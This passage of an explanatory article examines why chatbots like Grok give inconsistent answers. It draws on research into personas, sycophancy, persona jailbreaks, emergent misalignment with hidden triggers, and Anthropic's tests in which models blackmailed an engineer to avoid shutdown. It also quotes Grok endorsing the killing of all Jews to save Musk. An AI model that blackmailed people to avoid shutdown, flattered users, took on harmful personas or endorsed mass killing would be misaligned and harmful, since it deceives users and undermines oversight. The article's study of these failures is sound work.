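xAI said that its other Grok services were unaffected. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that people could still chat with Grok privately after the company froze the account on X. Somebody who put the same question to both on the morning of 8 July might therefore have got very different answers, even with the same model behind them.

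At the time, Czopek and NPR linked the posts to another instruction. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI removed both this line and the obsolete instructions on 8 July. Since both were in force when the posts appeared, the timing can't show which was responsible, and they may have worked together. xAI's experiments could show which one was responsible, but its statement gives no figures for how often Grok praised Hitler with and without each line.

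The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a more controlled test of Grok's instructions. Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its developer interface, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt.

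According to FlowingData (2025), which quotes the newspaper, the updates up to 11 July moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third to the left. The summaries do not include how often the reporters repeated each question, so chance may explain some of the smaller shifts.

Instructions are popular with operators because they work quickly. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates what AI can do, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. Operators can delete a harmful line just as quickly, as xAI did in July. To catch one beforehand, they have to test every change, which slows the process somewhat.

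Publishing the system prompt helps outsiders tell whether an answer changed because of new instructions or by chance, but only if the published version is complete. Willison could not find the line about offending people in the history of xAI's published prompts. Testers can avoid the operator's instructions by using a version of the model without them. The Decoder reports that one such version for businesses, "Unprompted Grok", gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. But people who tag Grok on X get replies shaped by xAI's instructions.

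## Why do wording, pressure and role-play change the answer?

Like hidden instructions, the user's words are part of the context and can change the answer. A question may hint at the answer the user hopes for, set a mood or invite the chatbot to play a role. These cues can have large effects because of how developers train the models.

### One model, many characters

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of books, news articles, forum posts and computer code. To do this well, it has to continue a physicist's lecture differently from a teenager's diary, so the resulting base model can write in almost any voice. A later stage, called post-training, fine-tunes the model with example conversations and rewards for good replies, so that its default persona is one character, a helpful AI assistant.

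Much of the base model's behaviour survives post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. The model continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, generating the rest of the file instead of a poem.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes everything a chatbot writes as role-play. A conversation begins with a text, usually hidden from the user, that describes an assistant, and the model continues it with what that assistant would plausibly say. Each new message adds to the description or overrides some of it, so a user can steer the chatbot into a very different role, sometimes without meaning to.

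They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player chooses an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot that has agreed to "think of" an object normally has none stored anywhere. It generates each yes or no to fit the earlier answers, and when the guesser gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits equally well. (A model that writes hidden notes before replying could record an object there.)

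Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot could be playing any of many characters when a conversation opens, and that each further sentence rules some of them out. Two sessions that start with the same question can therefore end with different characters and opposite answers, and neither answer need reflect a settled opinion.

The role-play account also suggests how to catch a chatbot that is playing a dishonest character. Regenerating an answer doesn't expose an error that the chatbot repeats each time, and it may not expose a lie either. But a dishonest character has to tell different people different things. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a car dealer who lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A user can expose the contradiction by playing both buyers in separate sessions.

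Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and thought it unclear how well their account would fit models after post-training. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, argue that it still largely fits. They think post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model learned in pre-training. As evidence, they cite replies that make sense for a human character but not for a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

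Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, began its answer with "No", and then apologised and confirmed that it was true. The immediate cause seems to be a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had picked up two incompatible ideas about its character, namely that the assistant is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to questions that look like tricks. They have no direct evidence for this, and the bias alone might explain the reply.

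Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude models answered questions about values differently when asked "what does Claude think" instead of "what do you think". They take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the Claude persona. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Measuring distance from the default persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for personas inside three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They proceeded as follows:

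1. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The team dropped roles that a model hardly ever took on.
3. For each remaining role, they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while it generates a reply.
4. They calculated the same average for the default assistant and subtracted the average of all the roles from it.

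The result, called the Assistant Axis, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A reply's position along it is a number that measures how close the model was to its default persona.

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the team pushed the activations away from the assistant end. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and the user asked its name, the unaltered model identified itself as Qwen, a language model. The altered model claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. The same direction exists in base models, where it favours helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from people who appear in the pre-training text.

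Asking a chatbot to play a character can greatly change what it will say. Lu and colleagues asked chatbots harmful questions with and without a system prompt that assigned a character likely to comply, such as an eco-extremist who promotes violence. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 4.5% of replies were harmful without the character, compared with 65.3% to 88.5% with it. These prompts were jailbreaks, designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, so an ordinary story or game would probably have a smaller effect.

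A role can also influence a later answer on another subject. In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful question. The further its first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often its second reply was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The kind of character also mattered, as the "demon" gave more harmful replies than the "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

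Anthropic had earlier found similar patterns of activity for individual character traits, and it cited Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as an example of an unwanted personality change. This is compatible with xAI's explanation, because instructions that lead a chatbot to match the tone of a hateful thread in effect describe a hateful character.

### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also change its answer when no one has asked it to play a role. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) cite studies from 2022 and 2023 by Perez, Sharma and others, which found that language models tend to endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Irpan and colleagues measure this sycophancy by adding a user's opinion to a multiple-choice question. For example, the user says they like answer A, which is 5, and then asks for 2 + 2.

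With such hints, Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, avoided the suggested wrong answer only 49% of the time. Irpan and colleagues then ran each question without the hint, recorded the model's activations and copied them into the run with the hint. This raised the rate to 86%. Copying the activations at only one layer (one of the model's successive stages of computation) raised it to 65%.

They copied activations only for the prompt, not the reply, so much of the damage must happen while the model is processing the question, before it starts to answer.

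Irpan and colleagues cite other research showing that sycophancy increases with model size and with training to follow instructions. This is plausibly because post-training rewards replies that people like, and people often like agreement. Pre-training probably contributes too. Marks and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers found internal features that are active when a model reads human flattery. Amplifying these features made the assistant sycophantic.

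Pushback after an answer is harder to judge than a hint before it, since users sometimes object for good reason. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 questions right and the user objects to every answer without giving a reason. If the chatbot changes half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, it loses 40 right answers and corrects at most ten wrong ones, so its score drops from 80 to 50 or less. Changing an answer makes sense only when the objection contains information, such as a fact or a counterexample, or comes from someone who objects mainly to wrong answers. ChatGPT had no such reason to drop its correct answer about the R in Vermont.

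### Long conversations

Pressure can also build over many turns. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations with the three open models, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing tasks, but drifted well away from it when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

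What the user writes may matter more than the number of turns. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models near the assistant end. The models moved away from that end when users demanded that the chatbot stop hedging and describe its inner experience, made very personal confessions, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice.

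A practical question might therefore bring a chatbot back to its default persona fairly quickly. But real users write each message in response to the last reply, so a strange reply may prompt an even stranger question. Someone who sees only the last exchange won't know how the conversation got there.

Repeated rejection can cause a different kind of change. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, gave Gemma 3 27B a task and then rejected its replies in neutral words for up to 20 turns. As Soligo and colleagues had found earlier in 2026, the model began to produce text that resembled emotional distress. In one version, the system prompt mentioned a command the model could use to delete itself. The model used the command in some conversations with repeated rejection, but never in the control conversations, which had no repeated rejection. Among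 the models Gautam and colleagues considered, only the Gemma family reliably became "frustrated" in this way, so the result may not apply to chatbots in general.

### Why the character is so often a murderous machine

When a user asks an AI to reveal its secret wishes, the best-known characters that fit the part are villains. Shanahan and colleagues mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and warn that a model trained on many such stories may imitate them. The character can also come from outside film. In one test, the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning was written for it and mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues, who ran the test, consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had rewarded an interest in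 paperclips.

In May 2026 Anthropic used the same idea to explain a test result it had published in 2025. In the test, AI models worked as office agents in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model could learn from emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4, sometimes tried to blackmail him. In a post on X, quoted by Dataconomy, Anthropic said the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

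The claim made headlines, including Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The technical account by Kutasov and colleagues is more cautious and describes two causes. Claude's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of an AI acting on its own with tools. In the unfamiliar office scenario, the model therefore fell back on its expectations from pre-training about how an AI would behave in a dramatic story. Kutasov and colleagues think it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

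In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character and to have influenced the model less when it played other AIs.

They also trained a base model further on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one given only the chat training, even though the stories were not about blackmail. With a larger set that combined stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have), the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

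This shows that stories can influence behaviour, but not that evil-AI stories caused the blackmail. Good examples might help regardless of the original cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A more direct test would remove the stories about evil AIs from pre-training and see whether the blackmail stopped. Kutasov and colleagues report no such experiment. They also say they don't know which features of the good stories made the difference.

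Marks and colleagues cite better evidence for a causal link from Tice and colleagues (2026), who changed how often descriptions of AI behaviour appeared in pre-training data. More descriptions of harmful AIs led to a more harmful assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of good AIs led to a better one. So fiction about evil machines plausibly contributed to the blackmail, but nobody has measured by how much.

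### When narrow training changes the character

In some experiments, models have endorsed harm beyond any single role. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards, in response to questions unrelated to code, the model claimed that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend.

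The researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and also trained several comparison models.

| What the fine-tuning data contained | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | 20% misaligned |
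| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but at the user's request (for a lesson, for example) | No similar misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No similar misalignment, though the model obeyed harmful requests |

The fourth row is the most informative. The code was the same but its apparent purpose changed, so bad code alone cannot explain the effect. A programmer who supplies flawed code for a lesson is being helpful, while one who slips it into a customer's program is probably careless or malicious. Marks and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the model's default character more like the sort of person who would have given the training answers. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) supports this. It describes a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o that controls much of the effect and is also active when the model processes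 quotations from morally questionable characters.

Larger and newer models were more susceptible. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for weaker models. The training data doesn't have to involve code either. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it generate sequences of numbers, which included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned on the sequences alone. This also caused misalignment, especially when the test questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences generated without the instruction to be evil had almost no such effect.

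The code models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format their answers as program code, and some models that had seemed normal began to give them. In another experiment, a model gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass many ordinary tests and still give an appalling answer to a slightly different prompt.

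A misalignment rate of 20% also means that 80% of the answers were acceptable by the same standard, so one question could get a decent answer in one run and a call for human enslavement in the next. But the 20% is an average over eight questions chosen for the test, and the rate for any one of them may have been very different. Betley and colleagues also caution that their tests may not predict whether a model could cause harm in practice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so these results don't suggest that commercial chatbots routinely have this problem.

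### The trouble with "it was only role-play"

Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", whether it is acting as a polite assistant or a killer robot. People often dismiss an alarming reply because the chatbot was only playing a role, but if every reply is role-play, that is no reason to ignore one reply rather than another.

The objection that a chatbot was only playing a role can be tested. If an invited role caused a harmful answer, that answer should become rare without the invitation. Lu and colleagues found this pattern, with 65.3% to 88.5% of replies harmful when the model had an assigned character and at most 4.5% when it did not. Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned models do not fit it, because they gave harmful answers though nobody had asked them to play a villain.

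A role can also guide actions. Shanahan and colleagues note that if a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account, a user tricked into sending away real money is harmed even if the chatbot was playing a part. In the blackmail tests, some models reasoned in character that they should make a threat and then made it, although the company and the engineer were fictional. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which leading models working as agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

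A chatbot's endorsement of killing in a conversation is also weak evidence of what it would do with tools and a task. It may behave quite differently then, because the new context can call up another persona. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, whose chat-based safety training had been enough for conversations but not for work as an agent. Evidence from one setting, whether reassuring or alarming, has limited value in the other.

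It is also unclear whether the persona explains everything a model does. Marks and colleagues compare two extreme views, one in which the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, and another in which it is like an alien creature behind a mask, with aims the character does not share. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin toss would decide its task, with heads for a harmless probability problem and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message in the user's voice, not the assistant's. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

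The bias persisted across 50 versions of the test, including ones in which tails led to the preferred task. The base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had evidently spread the assistant's preferences to text the assistant was not supposed to be writing. Here the preference was for the harmless task, but the result shows that a model's tendencies are not always confined to one character. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles which view is right.

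### Keeping the model near its default persona

One remedy acts on the model while it is generating a reply. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and correct the activations whenever they fall below it, a method they call activation capping:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis, h·v is the position along it and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and v has length 1, a position of 7 makes h·v − τ equal to 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. A position of 2 makes h·v − τ equal to −3, which is smaller than 0, so the formula adds 3 units of v, raising the position to 5.

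In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. None of the tests measured creative writing or requested role-play, which a cap could plausibly make worse. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots cannot apply it themselves.

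### Training for consistency

Consistency training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant cues. In the most direct version, the developer first records the model's own reply to a plain question. The developer then adds a cue, such as the user's mistaken opinion, and trains the model to give the recorded reply anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

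loss = −[log P(y given x₁) + log P(y given x₂) + …]

where y is the recorded reply and x₁, x₂ and so on are versions of the question with cues. If the model gives y a probability of 0.1 after a cue, that version adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1.

Irpan and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy in several Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. Another version, which trains the model to have similar activations with and without the cue, worked about as well against sycophancy but less well against jailbreaks. Results were generally worse when the team used replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of recording fresh ones.

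Gautam and colleagues extended the method to personas. A list of individually harmless biographical facts about a person, such as Hitler, could lead Gemma 3 27B to adopt that person's identity and views. After they trained the model on 200 examples about Hitler mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, it no longer adopted the identity of any of the 44 characters in the test, 43 of whom had not appeared in training. Training on recorded replies also reduced the frustration after repeated rejection to almost nothing, but three versions based on internal activity made it worse.

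Broader training on good conduct can help too. Kutasov and colleagues compared several additions to Claude Sonnet 4's training by the average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
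| A larger set of such scenarios with reasons | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because those conversations differed so much from the test. Training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

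Consistency training has a more basic limit. It trains the model to match its own reply to the plain question, so if that reply is wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer to every version of the question. This problem applies to values as well as facts. Gautam and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can strengthen misalignment a model already has.

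## What did Grok say about killing half the world's population?

At the start of December 2025, Grok said in public replies to hypothetical questions on X that it would sacrifice up to about half of humanity to save Elon Musk's brain, and that it would kill every Jewish person in the world to save it. Its answers were inconsistent. When Gizmodo posed the dilemma about Jews soon afterwards, Grok said it would destroy Musk's brain instead.

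### The posts on X

The fullest early report is Landymore's *Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person on the Planet*, from the technology site Futurism. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Says It Would Kill Every Jewish Person* reports that an X user asked the question early on a Monday. That was probably 1 December, since Hagg.ai (2025), which tracks news about antisemitism, lists an Engadget article about the posts under 2 December.

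The dilemma involved a switch that would vaporise either Musk's brain or the world's Jewish population, which Grok estimated at 16 million. Grok replied "I'd vaporize the latter", on the grounds that 16 million was "far below my ~50% global threshold (~4.1B)". According to the reply, Musk's possible long-term impact on billions of people outweighed any loss up to that threshold. The reply ended with a request for the user's view.

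In a separate reply, to a question about its upper limit, Grok gave the figure as about 50% of the Earth's 8.26 billion people.

The first reply is no longer on X, but Mediaite published a screenshot and Gizmodo refers to an archived copy. The evidence for the second reply is weaker. Landymore quotes it, and Mediaite cites Yahoo News for it, but Yahoo News republishes other outlets' articles and may have republished Landymore's. The limit is still well documented, because the screenshot of the first reply also contains the 50% and 4.1 billion figures.

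These reports only paraphrase the question and don't name the person who asked it. Grok's reply repeats two options and picks one, so the question was probably a forced choice. Replying on X may also have affected the answer. PolitiFact notes that Grok's public replies there are often under 450 characters. The reply about Jews has about 270, which leaves little room to express doubts or reject the question.

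The order of the replies is uncertain. Raw Story's *Elon Musk's Grok AI argues it's better to vaporize all Jews* and Landymore both place the half-of-humanity answer after the reply about Jews. But the reply about Jews already mentions "my" threshold, which suggests that Grok had given the threshold earlier, perhaps in the same thread. If so, the threshold was already in the context, and Grok only had to continue the pattern by comparing 16 million with 4.1 billion. The wording doesn't prove this, because a language model can generate "my threshold" without having stated one.

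The user chose the victims, but Grok's reply still endorsed a genocide of Jews. Grok had also praised Hitler in July, and Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk* reports that the chatbot had produced Holocaust denial the month before this reply.

### Two limits, one argument

Landymore quotes a third reply, about a self-driving car that must hit either Musk or a million homeless people. Grok again saved Musk, but this time its limit was "say, 1 billion lives". If two billion people were at risk, this reply would imply sparing them, while the reply about the switch would imply killing them.

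The two scenarios differ, and the word "say" shows that the billion is a rough figure. But both replies justify saving Musk by his possible benefit to billions of people, which would be the same whether a car or a switch did the killing. Neither reply gives a calculation for its limit. Half of humanity and one billion are both round numbers, and Grok may have produced them because they sounded suitable.

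Grok called its reasoning utilitarian, but utilitarian reasoning doesn't support the answer. A utilitarian would have to show that Musk's survival adds more wellbeing than the deaths of 4.1 billion people would remove. "Could benefit billions" doesn't show this, because a benefit can be as small as a cheaper car, while each victim would lose their life. Killing half of humanity would also kill about half of the people who were supposed to benefit. The reply also includes Musk's future achievements but leaves out anything the victims might have achieved.

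According to Landymore, Grok called the dilemmas a "classic trolley problem". But the utilitarian answer to that problem is to save the larger number of people, and Grok chose to save the smaller.

### The flattery of November 2025

Grok had been praising Musk to an absurd degree about two weeks earlier. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk*, a user-edited chronology that the site had not yet confirmed, traces the episode to 18 November, the day xAI released Grok 4.1. When a user asked about Musk's physique, mind and relationship with his children, Grok said he had a lean and wiry body and a genius-level mind. The next day it conceded that the basketball player LeBron James was the better athlete, but preferred Musk for "holistic fitness".

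Other users then looked for a comparison that Musk would lose. The examples in Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* include a fight with Mike Tyson, an American football draft in which Grok picked Musk over Peyton Manning, and a claim that Musk would be a better communist than Stalin.

One earlier question closely resembled the December dilemma. The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment* reports that a user asked Grok whether it would flip a switch to wipe out Slovakia, a country of about five and a half million people, or disable Musk's brain. Grok chose to wipe out Slovakia. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* reports that this post also disappeared later. So the user in December was reusing a question, or at least a format, that had already produced a shocking answer.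 Engadget describes the December question as a deliberate test of what violence Grok would justify.

Musk responded in a post on 20 November that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me" (reproduced in MobileSyrup, 2025). Adversarial prompting means wording a request so that a model does something its developers tried to prevent.

This explanation fits some of the posts better than others. Know Your Meme describes users goading Grok into increasingly grotesque comparisons, and someone who asks whether Musk would be the best at drinking urine clearly wants an absurd reply. But The Daily Beast points out that many of the prompts were open-ended. The question that started the episode was plain. Engadget quotes another plain question, about the greatest person in modern history, which Grok answered by naming Musk. Engadget also notes that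 Musk did not explain how such straightforward questions could count as adversarial.

In its December article, Engadget added that a company should test an update with "gotcha prompts" before releasing it. This objection holds even if Musk was right, because a hostile question can reveal a tendency to flatter him but doesn't create it.

The timing fits 404 Media's suspicion that somebody had altered Grok, because the praise spread within a day or two of Grok 4.1's release. But xAI's published system prompts are evidence against it. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that xAI had updated them three days earlier. One new instruction was that Grok should not base its replies on beliefs stated by Musk or xAI, or in earlier Grok posts. Nothing in the update clearly explained the flattery, but The Verge adds that a system prompt is only one way to shape a model's behaviour.

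Know Your Meme also cites a report that Grok 4.1 performed worse than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy. The report is less relevant than it looks because such measures concern deference to the user, while Grok's answers favoured its owner, whom many of these users were mocking.

The Verge also found that the flattery seemed to occur only in Grok's public replies on X. When its reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk with LeBron James, it answered that James had a "significantly better physique". This was one question in one conversation, but it suggests that testing the private chatbot may not show how Grok behaves on X.

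The praise soon became milder. According to The Daily Beast, The Washington Post found that Grok had moved Musk from first place among all humans to the top ten. If xAI made a correction, it didn't prevent the December replies.

### Gizmodo's retest

After reading Futurism's report, a Gizmodo reporter asked Grok to choose between destroying Musk's brain and killing the world's Jews. Grok chose to destroy Musk's brain. The reporter then asked what Grok would do if doing so would also destroy Grok. It gave the same answer, "without a millisecond of hesitation", and described itself as replaceable.

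Gizmodo nevertheless wrote in its headline that Grok "would still choose" to kill all Jews. The headline matches the deleted post on X but contradicts Gizmodo's own test. Someone who read only the headline would conclude that a second test had confirmed the first answer.

The retest reversed the answer in the posts on X. If Grok would not sacrifice 16 million people for Musk, its limit must be below 16 million, less than 1/250 of the 4.1 billion it had stated before.

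The follow-up question adds less evidence than a second test would, because Grok's earlier choice to destroy Musk's brain would normally have been part of the context for its next reply. The follow-up mainly shows that Grok kept to its answer when faced with its own destruction, a point at which AI villains in fiction tend to change theirs.

The humane reply also wrongly put the number of living Jews at six million, "or whatever the actual current number is". Gizmodo suggests that Grok had reproduced the number of Jews who died in the Holocaust, which is plausible because that number and the word "Jews" appear together so often in text. Gizmodo also connects the mistake with Grok's earlier Holocaust denial, but that is a much bigger claim, since mixing up two numbers is not the same as denying a genocide. The reply that endorsed killing the Jews had the right number, so a reply's accuracy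 on such details is little guide to the quality of its verdict.

Gizmodo's test shows that Grok could give the opposite answer. It does not show why, because several things may have differed between the two conversations:

- **Surface.** The article doesn't state whether the reporter used X or the private chatbot. It mentions a "new chat window" in its test about the letter R, so the private chatbot is more likely.
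- **Version.** Grok 4.1 was the newest model at the time, but neither Gizmodo nor the reports on the original posts identify the version. xAI could also have changed the instructions in between.
- **Earlier turns.** The original question may have followed others in a thread, including one about Grok's limit. Gizmodo doesn't mention whether its own question opened a new conversation.
- **Wording.** Neither exact question is public, and even a small difference could have mattered.
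- **Number of runs.** Gizmodo describes one answer to the dilemma and one to the follow-up. It gives no count of how often it asked either question.

The publicity may have affected Grok's answer to Gizmodo. Futurism's report was already online, so if Grok searched the web before answering, it could have found criticism of its earlier reply.

### What is known and what is not

xAI is not known to have publicly explained the December posts. Landymore, Mediaite, Engadget and Gizmodo quote no statement from the company and don't mention asking for one. When Engadget asked xAI about the November flattery, including why the posts had disappeared, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". By contrast, after Grok praised Hitler in July, xAI tested the chatbot's instructions and published the lines it held responsible, as Willison recorded.

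The reply about Jews was removed, which suggests that somebody considered it unacceptable. The reports don't identify who removed it, and the removal doesn't show what went wrong.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X endorsed killing all Jews to save Musk's brain | Established | A screenshot and an archived copy, with matching text in several reports |
| Grok gave about half of humanity as its limit | Established | The figure appears in the same screenshot |
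| Grok also gave a limit of about 1 billion | Probable | Landymore quotes the reply, but the other reports do not mention it |
| Grok gave Gizmodo the opposite answer about Jews | Established for one test | Gizmodo's first-hand account, with a long quotation from the follow-up |
| Grok stated its general limit before it answered the question about Jews | Probable | The phrase "my ~50% global threshold" |
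| Grok 4.1 wrote the posts on X | Probable | It was the newest version, and xAI had released it two weeks earlier |
| One person asked all three questions on X | Unknown | The reports do not identify anyone |
| Grok usually gave one answer or the other | Unknown | Nobody has published a count |
| A particular instruction or piece of training caused the posts | Unknown | xAI has published no test like the one in July |

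### Possible causes

Several explanations could be true at once. For example, a general bias towards Musk might lead Grok to endorse mass killing only when the question allows no third option. A tester or xAI could check what each explanation predicts.

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training or instructions that favour Musk | Grok spares Musk much more often than other well-known inventors or executives in the same dilemma |
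| Steering by the user | The full thread or the user's profile contains text that pushes towards the answer, and the answer changes without that text |
| A forced choice | Grok rarely endorses the killing when the question also allows "neither" |
| A limit stated earlier in the thread | Timestamps show that the limit came first, and Grok answers differently in a new thread |
| Hostility towards Jews | Grok endorses the killing more often when the victims are Jews than when they are another group of 16 million |
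| The random draw | Identical questions under identical conditions get both answers |
| A difference between X and the private chatbot | The same question, sent to both at the same time, repeatedly gets different answers |
| A change to Grok before Gizmodo's test | xAI's records show one, or answers on the same surface shift abruptly from one date to the next |

A bias towards Musk fits the available evidence best. Grok's replies favoured him in comparisons of fitness, talent and moral character, and also over the population of Slovakia and the world's Jews. The Verge's comparison suggests that the bias mainly affected replies on X. If so, it would also explain why Gizmodo got a different answer, provided Gizmodo used the private chatbot. But journalists and users picked out the November examples because they were ridiculous, and The Verge's comparison rests on one reply.

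The answer about Slovakia also means that hostility towards Jews isn't needed to explain the December reply, though it may have contributed. Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six models. Failing to recognise antisemitism directed at Jews is different from being hostile to them, but a model that is poor at recognising it may be less likely to reject a question built around killing Jews.

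It is hard to rule out that the user steered Grok's answer without seeing the full thread, and even the thread might not be enough. In August 2026, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), citing Futurism, reported that users got Grok to repeat provocative claims about Musk that they had placed in their own profiles. A reader who saw only the question and the reply would have missed the text that influenced the answer. Nobody has reported anything similar about the December posts, and Grok may have handled profiles differently then.

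Outsiders can no longer check most of these explanations directly, because xAI has discontinued Grok 4.1. Testing a newer Grok would not settle the matter, because what Grok says about Musk has changed. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the chatbot was publicly criticising Musk for the people he associated with on X. xAI could still rerun the original questions, changing one condition at a time, if it kept the old model, its instructions and the complete text that Grok processed before each reply.

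## What do similar viral cases show?

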